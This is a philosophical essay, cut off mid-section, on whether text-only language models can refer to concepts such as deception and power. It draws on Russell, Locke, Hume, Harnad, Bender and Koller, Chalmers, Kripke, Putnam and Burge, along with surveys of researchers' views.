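# Whether Language Models Can Refer to Concepts They Have Never Experienced

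## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage continues. It can write the sentence "The minister deceived the committee to keep his power" although, on the usual view, it has never deceived anyone, fallen for a lie or held power. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the model's words are about deception and power, as they would be in a newspaper, or are only marks in a plausible order to which a human reader gives meaning. This dispute continues an older one in the philosophy of language over how words come to stand for things. It also matters in practice, because researchers search the internal workings of models for signs of deception, and developers ask models to report on their own conduct. The value of both efforts depends partly on whether anything in a model is about deception.

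Reference is the relation between a word or internal state and the thing, property or event it is about, which is its referent. In the example sentence, "the minister" and "the committee" refer to a particular person and a particular body if the surrounding text supplies them, but in a short story they refer to no actual person or body. The general words "deceived" and "power" have referents in fiction as well as in fact. "Deceived" refers to a kind of act, roughly getting someone to believe what one takes to be false, and "power" refers to a capacity to bring things about, in this case through an office. The puzzle concerns these general words, so it arises even if the minister is invented.

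A concept is what a thinker uses to sort things into a kind and to draw conclusions about them. Someone with the concept of deception can tell a lie from an honest mistake, and expects people to be angry when they discover they were deceived. A person can have either the concept or the English word for it without having the other. Deception, power, intention and goal are agency-related concepts, which means they concern what agents do, want or can bring about.

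### Words, internal states and understanding

People often confuse three questions about the model's sentence: whether its words refer, whether the internal states that produced those words refer, and whether the model understands what it wrote.

These questions can have different answers. Suppose a typesetter who reads no English sets the sentence in type. The printed word "deceived" still stands for deception because English speakers use it that way, even though the typesetter doesn't understand the sentence and the printing press has no internal states about ministers. Internal states may also refer in a creature that understands no words. A frog has no language, but a state in its visual system is plausibly about something small and moving in front of it.

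Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on this last distinction in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; published in a philosophy journal in 2026). They argue from the causal history of certain models that the models' internal states can refer. They expressly do not claim that the models understand language, perform linguistic acts or have any conception of truth, so denying that models understand language does not contradict their argument.

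"Understanding" can also mean more than one thing. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) classes both "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as errors. It proposes that current models have a good deal of functional understanding within limited domains, where they generalise systematically, pick up tasks from examples in the prompt and reason in several steps. They lack embodiment, continuous learning and the kind of stable internal state that would support human-like experiential understanding. By this distinction, a model has some functional understanding of the example sentence if it works out who holds the false belief and who stands to lose office. The distinction does not settle which kind of understanding, if either, reference requires.

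### How a model comes to produce the sentence

Training starts from text cut into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model encodes each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Given "The minister deceived the", a half-trained model might put a probability of 0.02 on "committee". The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it transforms its vectors) to make the token that actually follows more probable in that context. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to that token. If the token is "committee", raising *p* from 0.02 to 0.2 reduces the error from about 3.9 to about 1.6.

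This procedure uses only text, which for models of the early 2020s meant hundreds of billions of words, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière. It brings the vectors of tokens that occur in similar contexts close together, so "deceived" should end up near "misled" and "tricked".

Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers that are scored rather than compared with existing text. The score may come from people who rank the answers, from a second model trained to predict such rankings, or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A finished model's use of "deceived" therefore depends both on how people wrote and on which answers people or their tests rated highly.

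Many current systems take in more than text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" in a sense that can cover systems that process images, computer code and tool commands as well as language. It also describes agents that browse the web, run code and adapt to the results, so the consequences of their actions come back to them as input. "Never experienced" is strictly true only of a text-only model, one trained on written text without images, sound or a body. Text-only models remain the cleanest test case, because if their words or states can refer, then reference doesn't require a camera or a body.

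### Acquaintance, description and grounding

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell distinguished acquaintance from knowledge by description, a distinction that still shapes the debate. Acquaintance is direct awareness of a thing, which doesn't depend on inference or on knowing any truths about it. Someone looking at a brown table is acquainted with its shade of brown, and Russell thought that learning more facts about the shade could not make them know the shade itself any better. Knowledge by description is knowledge of a thing only as whatever fits a description. People today know Julius Caesar this way, for instance as the Roman dictator whom senators stabbed to death in 44 BC.

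Russell held that we know other people's minds by description. A person is acquainted with their own desires and feelings but has to infer anyone else's. Even the committee members who sat across from the minister therefore have only knowledge by description of his intention to mislead them. Most human knowledge of particular deceptions is also by description.

On Russell's account, the model and the committee still differ, because he held that every proposition a person can understand must consist entirely of parts with which that person is acquainted. The description of Caesar works because it ultimately breaks down into things the thinker has met directly. A text-only model has many descriptions of deception but, on Russell's account, nothing for them to break down into. His condition is open to dispute. Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), attacked the idea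 that bare sensation could serve as a foundation for knowledge, which he called the "Myth of the Given".

Writers on AI mostly discuss this question in terms of grounding, which is whatever connects a word or internal state to something beyond other words. In practice they use the term more loosely, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding.

Referential grounding connects a representation, such as the word "Paris" or a map of Paris, to the thing in the world it represents. Sensorimotor grounding connects a concept to representations of perception and movement in the same system, as the concept of football connects to the look of a pitch and the movement of a kick. It is hard to say what sight or movement would correspond to "deceived".

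Relational grounding connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male", or "deceived" to "lied", "believed" and "found out". It is grounding only in a loose sense, because it stays inside language, but it is the kind most readily available in text. Communicative grounding is how speakers make sure they mean the same thing, as when a committee member asks whether "deceived" means that the minister lied or only that he kept quiet. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. Epistemic grounding connects an expression to stored information. For example, MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, searched a base of medical rules before it suggested a treatment.

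Whether the model's words or states are about deception is a question of referential grounding. Other kinds of grounding matter to the extent that they help secure it. Sensorimotor grounding is the most likely to help, and many people would say it is what the model lacks. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that sensorimotor grounding connects one representation to another within a single system. We would still need to explain how the sensory representation refers to anything in the world.

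### Three things "experience" could mean

Someone might experience deception by perceiving a case of it, by taking part as deceiver or victim, or by feeling what it is like to deceive or be deceived. Philosophical arguments about experience usually use colour words as examples, and "red" differs from "deceived" in all three respects.

A person with normal colour vision can learn the word "red" by looking at red things while somebody names them. Deception has no look that can be pointed out in this way. If a minister lies well to a committee, an observer in the room sees a man who seems to be telling the truth. The observer finds out later, from a memo that shows what the minister knew and when he knew it. Much of the evidence for deception is of this sort: letters, minutes, testimony and dates that do not fit. A text-only model never saw the minister answer questions, but the observer who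 did see him learned little about the deception by watching. Power is even harder to perceive, since a minister still has it when he is asleep.

A person can learn about deception by taking part in it, but red has no equivalent, because being red gives an object no knowledge of the colour. Deception has two roles. The deceiver knows the plan while carrying it out, whereas the victim is unaware of the deception while it works and recognises it only in retrospect. Lacking a body does not rule a model out of either role, since people type falsehoods to chatbots and chatbots produce falsehoods in return. But a victim has to believe the falsehood, and a deceiver has to intend that belief, so whether a model can fill either role depends on whether models have beliefs and intentions, which is disputed.

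The way red looks is central to the concept, and many philosophers think that a person who had never seen colour would be missing something about red however much optics she had read. Deceiving has no single feel. A novice may sweat and a practised liar may feel nothing, but the committee ends up with a false belief either way. Victims may feel anger or shame, or nothing if they never find out. So no particular feeling is part of what "deceived" refers to. One can still hold that a person who has never felt betrayed doesn't fully understand what is bad about deception, but this gap in understanding does not stop their word from referring.

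An argument that a text-only model's "red" falls short needs a further premise before it applies to "deceived". But "deceived" poses its own difficulty for the model, because deception, unlike redness, requires minds. It consists of belief, intention and falsehood, and a system that did not understand those would fail to grasp deception even with perfect colour vision.

### How divided researchers are

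The available surveys cover understanding and knowledge but not reference. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software, in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Fifty-one percent agreed that some generative model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, could understand natural language "in some non-trivial sense". When the model also had images or sensor data, 67% agreed. For text-only models, 61% of respondents in the United States agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should, so some of the disagreement may be about what the word means.

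*NLP Meets the World* (2025) reports that researchers still have no agreed stance on some claims about cognition in models, partly because they disagree about what the claims mean.

A later survey offers only weak evidence that opinion has shifted since the even split of 2022. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports answers collected between November 2024 and January 2025 from 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, cognitive science and other fields. Only 36% marked language understanding as something current systems lack, which Højer and colleagues read as a change since 2022. But the 2022 statement was about what some model could do in principle, whereas the later survey asked respondents to tick which items on a list present systems lack. An unticked item is weak evidence that a respondent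 thinks systems have it, since 47% also left embodiment unticked, which systems such as ChatGPT plainly do not have. The answers are also older than most of the models now in use.

Answers also vary by profession. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, whether language models know things. Of the philosophers, 54% answered no and 11% yes, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists. These groups are small, and 11% of the philosophers is about six people. When asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists answered yes. The two professions also preferred somewhat different definitions of knowledge, and Fierro and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the disagreement about models.

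## The view that words need experience behind them

One answer to the puzzle is that "deceived" and "power" refer to nothing when the model uses them, because it has no experience behind the words. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) calls a version of this the most commonly accepted view of text-only models, but van Duijn and colleagues describe the field as deeply divided over whether models understand what they write.

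Serious defenders of the view that words need experience behind them hold that a word can refer to something through other words, in any number of steps, provided the chain ends in words the speaker learned from experience. A historian who has seen sick people and attended funerals can therefore refer to the Black Death. A cruder version, which requires people to have experienced whatever they talk about, would imply that nobody alive can. On the serious version, a text-only model has no words learned from experience for its chains to end in. Russell's requirement of acquaintance is one statement of the idea, but an older dispute over the word "power" is more relevant to the example.

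### Locke, Hume and Reid on "power"

John Locke held in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) that all our ideas come from experience, either through sensation, which tells us about outward things, or through reflection, the mind's awareness of its own operations. He traced the idea of power to both. We see fire melt gold and conclude that fire can make such a change and gold can undergo it. But Locke thought the senses give us only an obscure idea of active power, because a billiard ball that moves another only passes on the motion it received. He thought the clear idea comes from reflection, when we find that we can start or stop a train of thought, or move an arm, just by preferring to.

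Locke's "power" covers any ability to bring about or undergo a change, so the minister's power is only a special case of it.

David Hume accepted that ideas must come from experience but concluded that Locke had not found the experience behind the idea of power. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argued that every simple idea copies an earlier impression, meaning a sensation or feeling, and he recommended testing suspect words by asking which impression the supposed idea came from. Section 7 applies this test to "power". Someone who watches one billiard ball strike another sees the second ball move after the first, but sees nothing that compels it to move. Looking inward doesn't help either. We will an arm to rise and it rises, but if we perceived the power itself, Hume argued, we would know why the will can move the tongue and fingers but not the heart or liver. We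 would also know about the muscles and nerves through which the will acts, which people have to learn about from anatomists. A man whose arm has just become paralysed tries to move it and is surprised when nothing happens.

Hume first concluded that the word "power" seems to have no meaning at all. But he then argued that after many similar cases, the mind passes by habit from one event to expecting the next, and we feel this passage. That feeling is the impression behind "power". So the word has a meaning, but not the one speakers suppose, because it comes from a habit in the observer rather than from anything observed in the billiard balls.

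Hume's test is hard to use against language models because, strictly applied, it rules out the human word "power" as well as the model's. If people do refer to real capacities without an impression of them, a missing impression cannot explain why a model fails to. Hume's own solution, which traces the idea of power to the expectation people feel after seeing repeated sequences, helps the critics more. A model also forms expectations from repeated sequences, but they are about tokens, and there is no evidence that it feels anything as it forms them.

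Thomas Reid, in *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), rejected Hume's demand that the idea of power be traced to an impression. He agreed with Hume that we perceive power neither through the senses nor by looking inward. We are conscious of what the mind does, such as deciding, but a power is not something the mind does, since a person who says nothing still has the power to speak. Reid concluded that our conception of power is relative, meaning that we conceive of power through its relation to things we know better, namely its exertions and effects. For example, a committee knows a minister's power from the appointments he makes and the budgets he gets through.

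A text-only model seems able to have a relative conception of power, since it was trained on descriptions of many of power's effects. But Reid also thought that a being who was never conscious of its own voluntary exertion would probably have no conception of active power at all. He agreed with Locke on this point, and for both of them the experience that matters to "power" is awareness of one's own acting, which a camera would not supply.

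### Harnad's dictionary

The modern argument concerns symbols in machines. Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) starts from John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment. Searle imagined himself following rules for answering Chinese messages so well that outsiders took him for a native speaker, although he understood no Chinese. Harnad replaced the rule-follower with a learner who has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

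Harnad's thought experiment has two versions. In the easier one, an adult has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads to more unknown characters. This is very hard but perhaps possible, since people have deciphered ancient scripts. Harnad says they could do it because they already had a first language and knew a good deal about the world. In the harder version, the learner has no first language. Harnad thinks this learner could never get started, and that a machine that works only by manipulating symbols is in the same position.

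The argument for this view is a regress. A definition teaches someone what a word refers to only if they already know what the words in the definition refer to. They can look those words up too, but the same condition applies again, and because a dictionary is finite, they will eventually return to words they have already looked up. Some words must therefore get their referents in another way.

Harnad proposed that words get their meanings through the senses. A learner who sees many horses forms inner copies of the shapes that horses project onto the eye, then develops a detector for the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and the name "horse" attaches to that detector. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and could recognise the first zebra they saw. "Zebra" gets its grounding in the senses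 from the other two words. On this view, a person can refer to something they have never experienced if its description is grounded in things they have experienced.

Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Harnad's original problem concerned only symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules, whereas language models are neural networks. Searle's criticism covered networks as well. Harnad even proposed using networks to link names to objects, but he meant networks that learned from sensory patterns, which a network trained only on text does not receive.

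Harnad (2024) has since applied the argument to GPT-4 in *Language Writ Large*, written as a dialogue with the model. He argues that grounding always builds from the bottom up, so a system without directly grounded words cannot have indirectly grounded ones either. When GPT-4 defines "abstract", a human reader learns something because they already know what the defining words stand for. The model is like a dictionary in this respect, and Harnad describes its words as parasitic on the grounding of the people who wrote its training text. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because they work with text to which people have already given meaning.

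The experience that Harnad required in 1990 was the ability to tell apart, identify and describe the things a system's symbols stand for. He conceded that a system with this ability might still lack subjective meaning. His later dialogue treats the feeling of understanding as something separate, which GPT-4 also lacks. A robot with cameras and hands might therefore meet the condition for reference even if it felt nothing.

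The regress is hard to fault as an argument that a learner cannot acquire every word by definition. But it doesn't establish Harnad's further conclusion that the first words must come through the senses, and on Locke's account the clear idea of active power does not. Developers also train models on text that is not much like a dictionary, since it includes stories, quarrels, court reports and instructions as well as definitions.

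In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) claim to have found grounding inside models. They traced how a model uses information about its surroundings to predict a word, and located the process mainly in the middle layers. Their evidence concerns how a model uses this information once it has it. In a text-only model, the information also arrives as text, so a defender of the regress can ask how that text came to be about surroundings.

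### How many words must come from outside the dictionary

*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, 2014) quantifies the regress. It treats a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. A set of words is a grounding set if someone who already knew those words could learn all the others by looking them up in the right order.

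If a dictionary defined "deceive" by "mislead" and "mislead" by "deceive", a learner who knew neither word could learn neither from it. A grounding set must therefore contain at least one word from every such circle of definitions, and any set that does is sufficient. Once the learner knows those words, the remaining unknown words form no circles, so the definition of at least one of them uses only known words. The learner can look that word up and repeat the process until no unknown words remain.

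To find the smallest such set, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues first removed every word that no definition used, along with its own definition, and repeated this until no unused words were left. They call what remains the kernel. They then searched the kernel for the smallest set of words that breaks every circle of definitions. They could find an exact answer only for the two smaller dictionaries, and they report a close approximation for the two larger ones.

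| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (8.9%) | 373 (1.5%) |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (7.5%) | 452 (1.5%) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12.0%) | about 1,396 (1.5%) |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (11.5%) | about 1,094 (1.3%) |

In principle, then, a person could learn more than 98% of a dictionary from words alone. The defenders of grounding themselves concede this much to learning from text. But some words always remain that can't be learned this way, and by their argument a text-only model lacks all of them.

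The percentages describe definitions and do not measure how much experience a real learner needs. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the first meaning of each word and ignored grammar, treating each definition as an unordered set of words. This loses essential information about a word like "deceive", because "cause", "believe" and "false" in no particular order don't show who ends up with the false belief. They also think people almost certainly don't learn one starting set of words from experience and all the others from definitions. More realistically, people learn through a mix of experience and verbal instruction throughout life.

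The network doesn't determine whether "deceive" or "power" must be among the starting words either, since each dictionary has a huge number of equally small grounding sets. The largest part of the kernel is a block of words that all lead to one another through their definitions. These words are on average no more concrete than the words outside the kernel, though one might expect the starting words to name things a child can point at. People do learn them earlier and use them more often. The differences are modest, and many rare words have no concreteness ratings.

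Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues discuss an example close to the agency-related concepts. A learner can grasp "Schadenfreude" from the definition "glee at another's misfortune". They think the learner is more likely to get "misfortune" from further definitions but needs experience to learn "glee", with a teacher pointing to people who look and act gleeful and have reason to be. "Believe" would presumably work the same way. A teacher might point to a man searching the hall for an umbrella that he left on the train. The learner has to infer from the search that the man believes the umbrella is in the hall, and anyone who understood a written account of the search could infer the same thing.

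### The octopus

Bender and Koller gave the argument its best-known form for language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

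The octopus handles small talk well because it has intercepted plenty of it. A then sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. The octopus can reply with praise like B's, though it does not know what a coconut is. Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot help, because it has never been able to connect "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the cable.

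The story supports two separate claims. One is a prediction that a system trained only on the form of language will eventually reveal that it doesn't understand. This prediction has held up poorly. Bender and Koller put the bear emergency to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless answers, but later models give sensible ones. The philosopher David Chalmers (2023) observed in *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, slides for a debate at New York University, that text-only models excel at many non-linguistic tasks. A model's training text also covers far more than the two-person chat the octopus intercepted, and includes survival manuals.

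The other claim is that even perfect replies would not connect the octopus's words to bears. Nothing a model does in conversation can refute this, because the claim is about what makes words refer. Part of Bender and Koller's case for it depends on what speakers intend to communicate, but the part about experience applies the dictionary regress to messages on a cable instead of definitions on a page.

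The octopus story is less effective for words like "deceive". The octopus cannot reach the coconuts and bears on the islands, but it does deceive A by posing as B. If it intends A to believe that B is writing, it knows a case of deception firsthand, as the deceiver. Something might still stop its word "deceive" from referring to deception, but the obstacle would not be that deception is found only on land.

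### Embodied accounts of abstract words

Harnad's scheme defines most abstract words in terms of concrete ones, but the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued in *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999) that abstract concepts draw on experience directly. Many theories hold that the brain converts perception into arbitrary symbols that keep no trace of how things looked or felt. Barsalou objected that nobody had explained this conversion. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) calls this gap the "transduction problem" and lists it as one of the two popular criticisms of such theories. Barsalou proposed instead that the brain keeps partial records of perceptual states without converting them into such symbols. On his account, thinking about a chair consists of running some of those states again, which he calls simulation.

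Barsalou suggested that a person represents an abstract concept by simulating a whole event and attending to the relevant part of it. The simulation includes inner states, since he counted introspection as a source of perceptual symbols. In his main example, truth, someone hears that there is a balloon above a cloud, imagines the scene, then looks up and finds that the imagined scene fits the sky. On his account, the ordinary concept of truth comes from experiencing such a fit. Deception would need a longer scene, in which someone knows what a memo says, tells a committee the opposite and sees them accept it. The person simulating this scene would attend to the difference between what the speaker knows and what the listeners now believe.

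Feelings may also play a part. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues cite experiments by Kousta and co-workers that controlled for other differences between words and found that people recognised certain abstract words faster than concrete ones, apparently because of the abstract words' emotional associations. "Betrayal" could plausibly be one such word. But the participants only had to decide whether a string of letters was a word, so the result is evidence about how people process words, and little evidence about what the words refer to.

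In *Your Highness* (2005), the psychologist Thomas Schubert used Barsalou's theory to predict that people represent power partly as height, as phrases such as "high office" suggest. In the basic design of his six studies, participants saw the names of two groups, such as masters and servants, one above the other on a screen, and had to pick the more powerful group as fast as they could. They were faster when it was at the top. When they had to pick the powerless group instead, they were faster when it was at the bottom. Position was irrelevant to the task, so Schubert took the difference in speed as a sign that thinking about power involves simulating height.

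The replication record is mixed. Zanolie and colleagues, a group that included Schubert, reported in *Mighty Metaphors* (2012) that after people judged a word such as "king" or "servant" to be powerful or powerless, they identified a target faster if it appeared in the matching position on the screen, at the top for powerful words and at the bottom for powerless ones. A related effect on ratings did not replicate. In *High in the Hierarchy* (2007), Giessner and Schubert showed participants an organisation chart with a short or long vertical line between a manager and his team. In a sample of about 64, those who saw the long line rated the manager as more powerful, by about 0.55 of a standard deviation. When Klein and colleagues repeated the study with nearly 7,900 people for *Many Labs 2* (2018), the difference was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Because they tested ratings, their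 result does not refute the findings on reaction times.

Daniël Lakens offered a different explanation of those reaction times in *Polarity Correspondence in Metaphor Congruency Effects* (2012). "Up" and "powerful" are each the dominant end of a pair of opposites, and people respond faster when two dominant ends are paired. In a meta-analysis of experiments on words in vertical space, Lakens found that this explanation fitted the reaction times better than an automatic link between meaning and position. If he is right, the effect may come from the structure of the opposites and not require people to simulate height.

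Even a solid effect would be weak evidence that "power" needs experience to refer. The minister's power isn't a matter of physical height, and a person who had never associated power with height could still use the word for the same capacity. The association is also plain in English text, where people rise to power and fall from it, so a text-only model could learn it.

### Chalmers's thinkers without senses

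Barsalou's theory is about how people think, and it may not apply to every possible thinker. Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, uses this point to oppose the argument that language models cannot genuinely think because they lack senses and genuine thought requires senses. He doubts that the models lack senses and rejects the claim that genuine thought requires them.

Chalmers argues against the second by imagining a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and lacks even mental imagery. The idea goes back to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who described a man created floating in empty space, seeing nothing and with his limbs held apart so that he cannot feel them. Avicenna held that this man would still affirm that he exists. Unlike a pure thinker, the floating man has senses but does not use them. Chalmers begins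 with an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic. Such a system seems conceivable, and he holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is reason to think otherwise.

He then looks for a defeater, and each time finds that a weak claim about some thoughts is credible but the strong claim about all thoughts is not. One candidate is that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations. This is plausible for red but much less so for the number two, and he reads recent evidence on abstract fields such as mathematics as strongly favouring representations that belong to no particular sense. He notes that even Barsalou allows that AI systems might have such concepts. Another candidate is that all thought depends on relations to the thinker's surroundings. The familiar arguments make this plausible for thoughts about water, but they give no reason to think that "two plus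 two is four" depends on anything outside the thinker.

Harnad denies that such a system's symbols stand for numbers, so he could object that Chalmers assumes the point in dispute when he imagines the system judging that one plus one is two. Chalmers grants that his case is a quick overview and that science might yet discover a hidden feature that ties thought to sensing. His argument is better read as a challenge to the other side to explain why arithmetic would need eyes or skin, which the dictionary regress alone doesn't explain.

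His pure thinkers could have logical and mathematical concepts, as well as concepts of thinking, judging, cause, law, chance, truth and reference. They could also think that another thinker exists. They could not fully possess the concepts of red, painful or loud, or bodily concepts such as walking and dancing, and arguably they could have no concept of Barack Obama in particular. If such a being also exchanged text with others, it could learn to think about Obama much as newspaper readers do, though its concept of red would remain partial.

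Chalmers argues against the first premise by distinguishing three things people associate with a sense: input from outside, a certain kind of rich experience, and representations that resemble what they represent. Text gives a model the first. If any one of them is enough, as his working definition allows, a text-only model has a sense. This helps less than it seems to, because the learner with the Chinese dictionary also gets input from its pages. His more useful point is that a thinker could look for patterns in the text it receives and form theories about the world that produces them.

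### Where deception and power fall

Chalmers doesn't say whether a pure thinker, one without senses, could grasp deception or power, but his lists of concepts suggest an answer. The concepts he lists as open to a pure thinker include cause and falsehood, which are elements of deception, and judging, which is close to another element, believing. He also thinks such a being might grasp concepts of mental action, such as deciding, and acting on purpose seems to belong with those. Power in Locke's sense is a causal concept. The minister's power also involves other agents and what they will do when he gives an order, which a being that can think about other thinkers could in principle work out. But a pure thinker would only partly grasp some related concepts, such as the sting of betrayal and the strength of an arm, because they involve bodily feeling.

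Deception can also occur in text itself, so a training corpus contains actual lies but only descriptions of zebras. A forged letter or a false press release may be an act of deception, and the same archive may include the memo that exposes it. A reader trying to explain such contradictions would have reason to suppose that some writers state what they do not believe. A model trained on lies does not necessarily recognise them as lies, but their presence provides a way to connect "deceive" to its referent that is not available for "zebra".

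Locke and Reid demanded awareness of one's own willing, which is harder to set aside than the demand for senses. Chalmers gives his pure thinkers an inner life from the start, including the experience of thinking and reasoning, but he explicitly does not claim that language models have one. If a model has nothing like willing or believing, or has no access to it, it can know power and deception only from the outside. Reid said that we know power from its effects, but he thought people got the idea of it from their own exertion, and such a model would lack that source.

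## The view that reference is inherited from human speakers

Harnad's regress and Locke's demand for awareness of one's own willing both concern what a speaker must have experienced before their words can refer. In the 1970s several philosophers argued that a speaker needs very little experience of a word's referent, because other people have usually attached the word to it already. They held versions of externalism, the view that a word's referent depends partly on history and surroundings outside the speaker's head. If externalism is right, a model might get the referent of "deceived" from the people who wrote its training text, much as people today get the referent of "Julius Caesar" from the Romans.

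### How a name reaches people who never met its bearer

Saul Kripke sketched the causal theory of reference in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), where he argued against the theory that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, illustrate his argument with Luke, a logic student who has never heard of the mathematician Peano. Luke reads in a one-sentence article that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, and he texts this to a friend. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. On the description theory, Luke's "Peano" refers to Gödel, who fits the description, so the message is true. But most people would say that Luke has told his friend something false about Peano.

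Defenders of descriptions can reply that Luke has a less specific description in mind, such as "the person other people call Peano". That description picks out the right man, but only through other people's use of the name, which is what Kripke thought mattered.

In Kripke's theory, someone first fixes the reference of a name, as parents do when they name a baby, or as an astronomer might when naming whatever is disturbing a planet's orbit. Other people then pick up the name and pass it on. Kripke's example was a man who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman but can't tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist, and has forgotten who mentioned him. The man still refers to Feynman because a chain of conversations leads back to Feynman. Kripke added that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon"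 and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can meet it, or needs to.

### Water, elms and arthritis

Hilary Putnam made a similar case for general words in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that its lakes and seas contain XYZ instead of H2O. XYZ is a different compound that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart, so an English speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts and feelings when they said "water". Putnam held that the speaker on Earth nevertheless referred to H2O and his double to XYZ. When a person points to a glass and says "this is water", the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the sample, and finding out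 which liquids are the same can take a great deal of research.

Experts can also settle what a word refers to. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other members of his community could tell the two trees apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Some words, such as "chair", do not depend on it.

Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979) contains the argument that bears most directly on "deceive". Burge imagines a patient who knows a good deal about arthritis and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient gives up the idea and asks what else might be wrong. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, sensations and history up to that visit, living among people who also use "arthritis" for ailments outside the joints.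 Burge concludes that this second man has no beliefs about arthritis, because the word means something else in his community. The two men's beliefs differ only because the people around them use the word differently.

The water example depends on hidden chemistry, whereas the patient could have corrected his mistake with a dictionary. Burge's reasoning should therefore apply to any word that a person can use while only partly understanding it. But his conclusion is about what the patient believes, so it applies to a model's internal states only if they are enough like beliefs. Applying it to the model's words requires less.

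### From people's text to a model's words

Mandelkern and Linzen apply these ideas to models by imagining ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell out Luke's sentence. The trail refers to nobody, because nothing connects its shape with Peano, whereas Luke's message refers to Peano through the people who used the name before him. A critic might say that a text-only model is like the ants, because it receives only the forms of words, and a form alone does not determine a referent. They reply that the forms the model receives have a history of use. Luke's case suggests that such a history can supply a referent even to someone who gets it wrong.

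Their claim concerns semantic reference, what a word stands for in the language. They set aside speaker's reference, what a particular speaker means to pick out. They say only that the history may be enough, because Luke refers to Peano as a member of a speech community, and a model may not be one. They point out, in favour of membership, that models converse in fairly ordinary ways. If membership also requires drawing the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", they expect models to do well, since models are best at learning connections between words. If it requires choosing between the senses of an ambiguous word, the context and the model's own vectors can show whether "kiwi" stands for the fruit or the bird. They leave open whether a model can intend, even implicitly, to follow the community's use.

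Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only through text on a screen he controls with his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send sensible messages, including one about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most readers to agree that he refers to Peano. The example is good evidence that reference does not require eyes or hands, but it is weaker evidence about models. Izzy is a human who asks to be let out, and readers may credit him with reference because they assume he has a mind.

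### Whether "power" and "deceive" work like "water"

Most of the words in the minister sentence are not names. Steffen Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), extends the argument to a much larger class of words. He starts from Kripke's suggestion that people could have introduced "gold" by pointing to some items and applying the word to the substance that almost all of them are made of. Later speakers pick up "gold" from one another just as they pick up a name. A model does not normally introduce words, so Koch thinks that differences in how people first introduced them don't affect whether it can refer with them.

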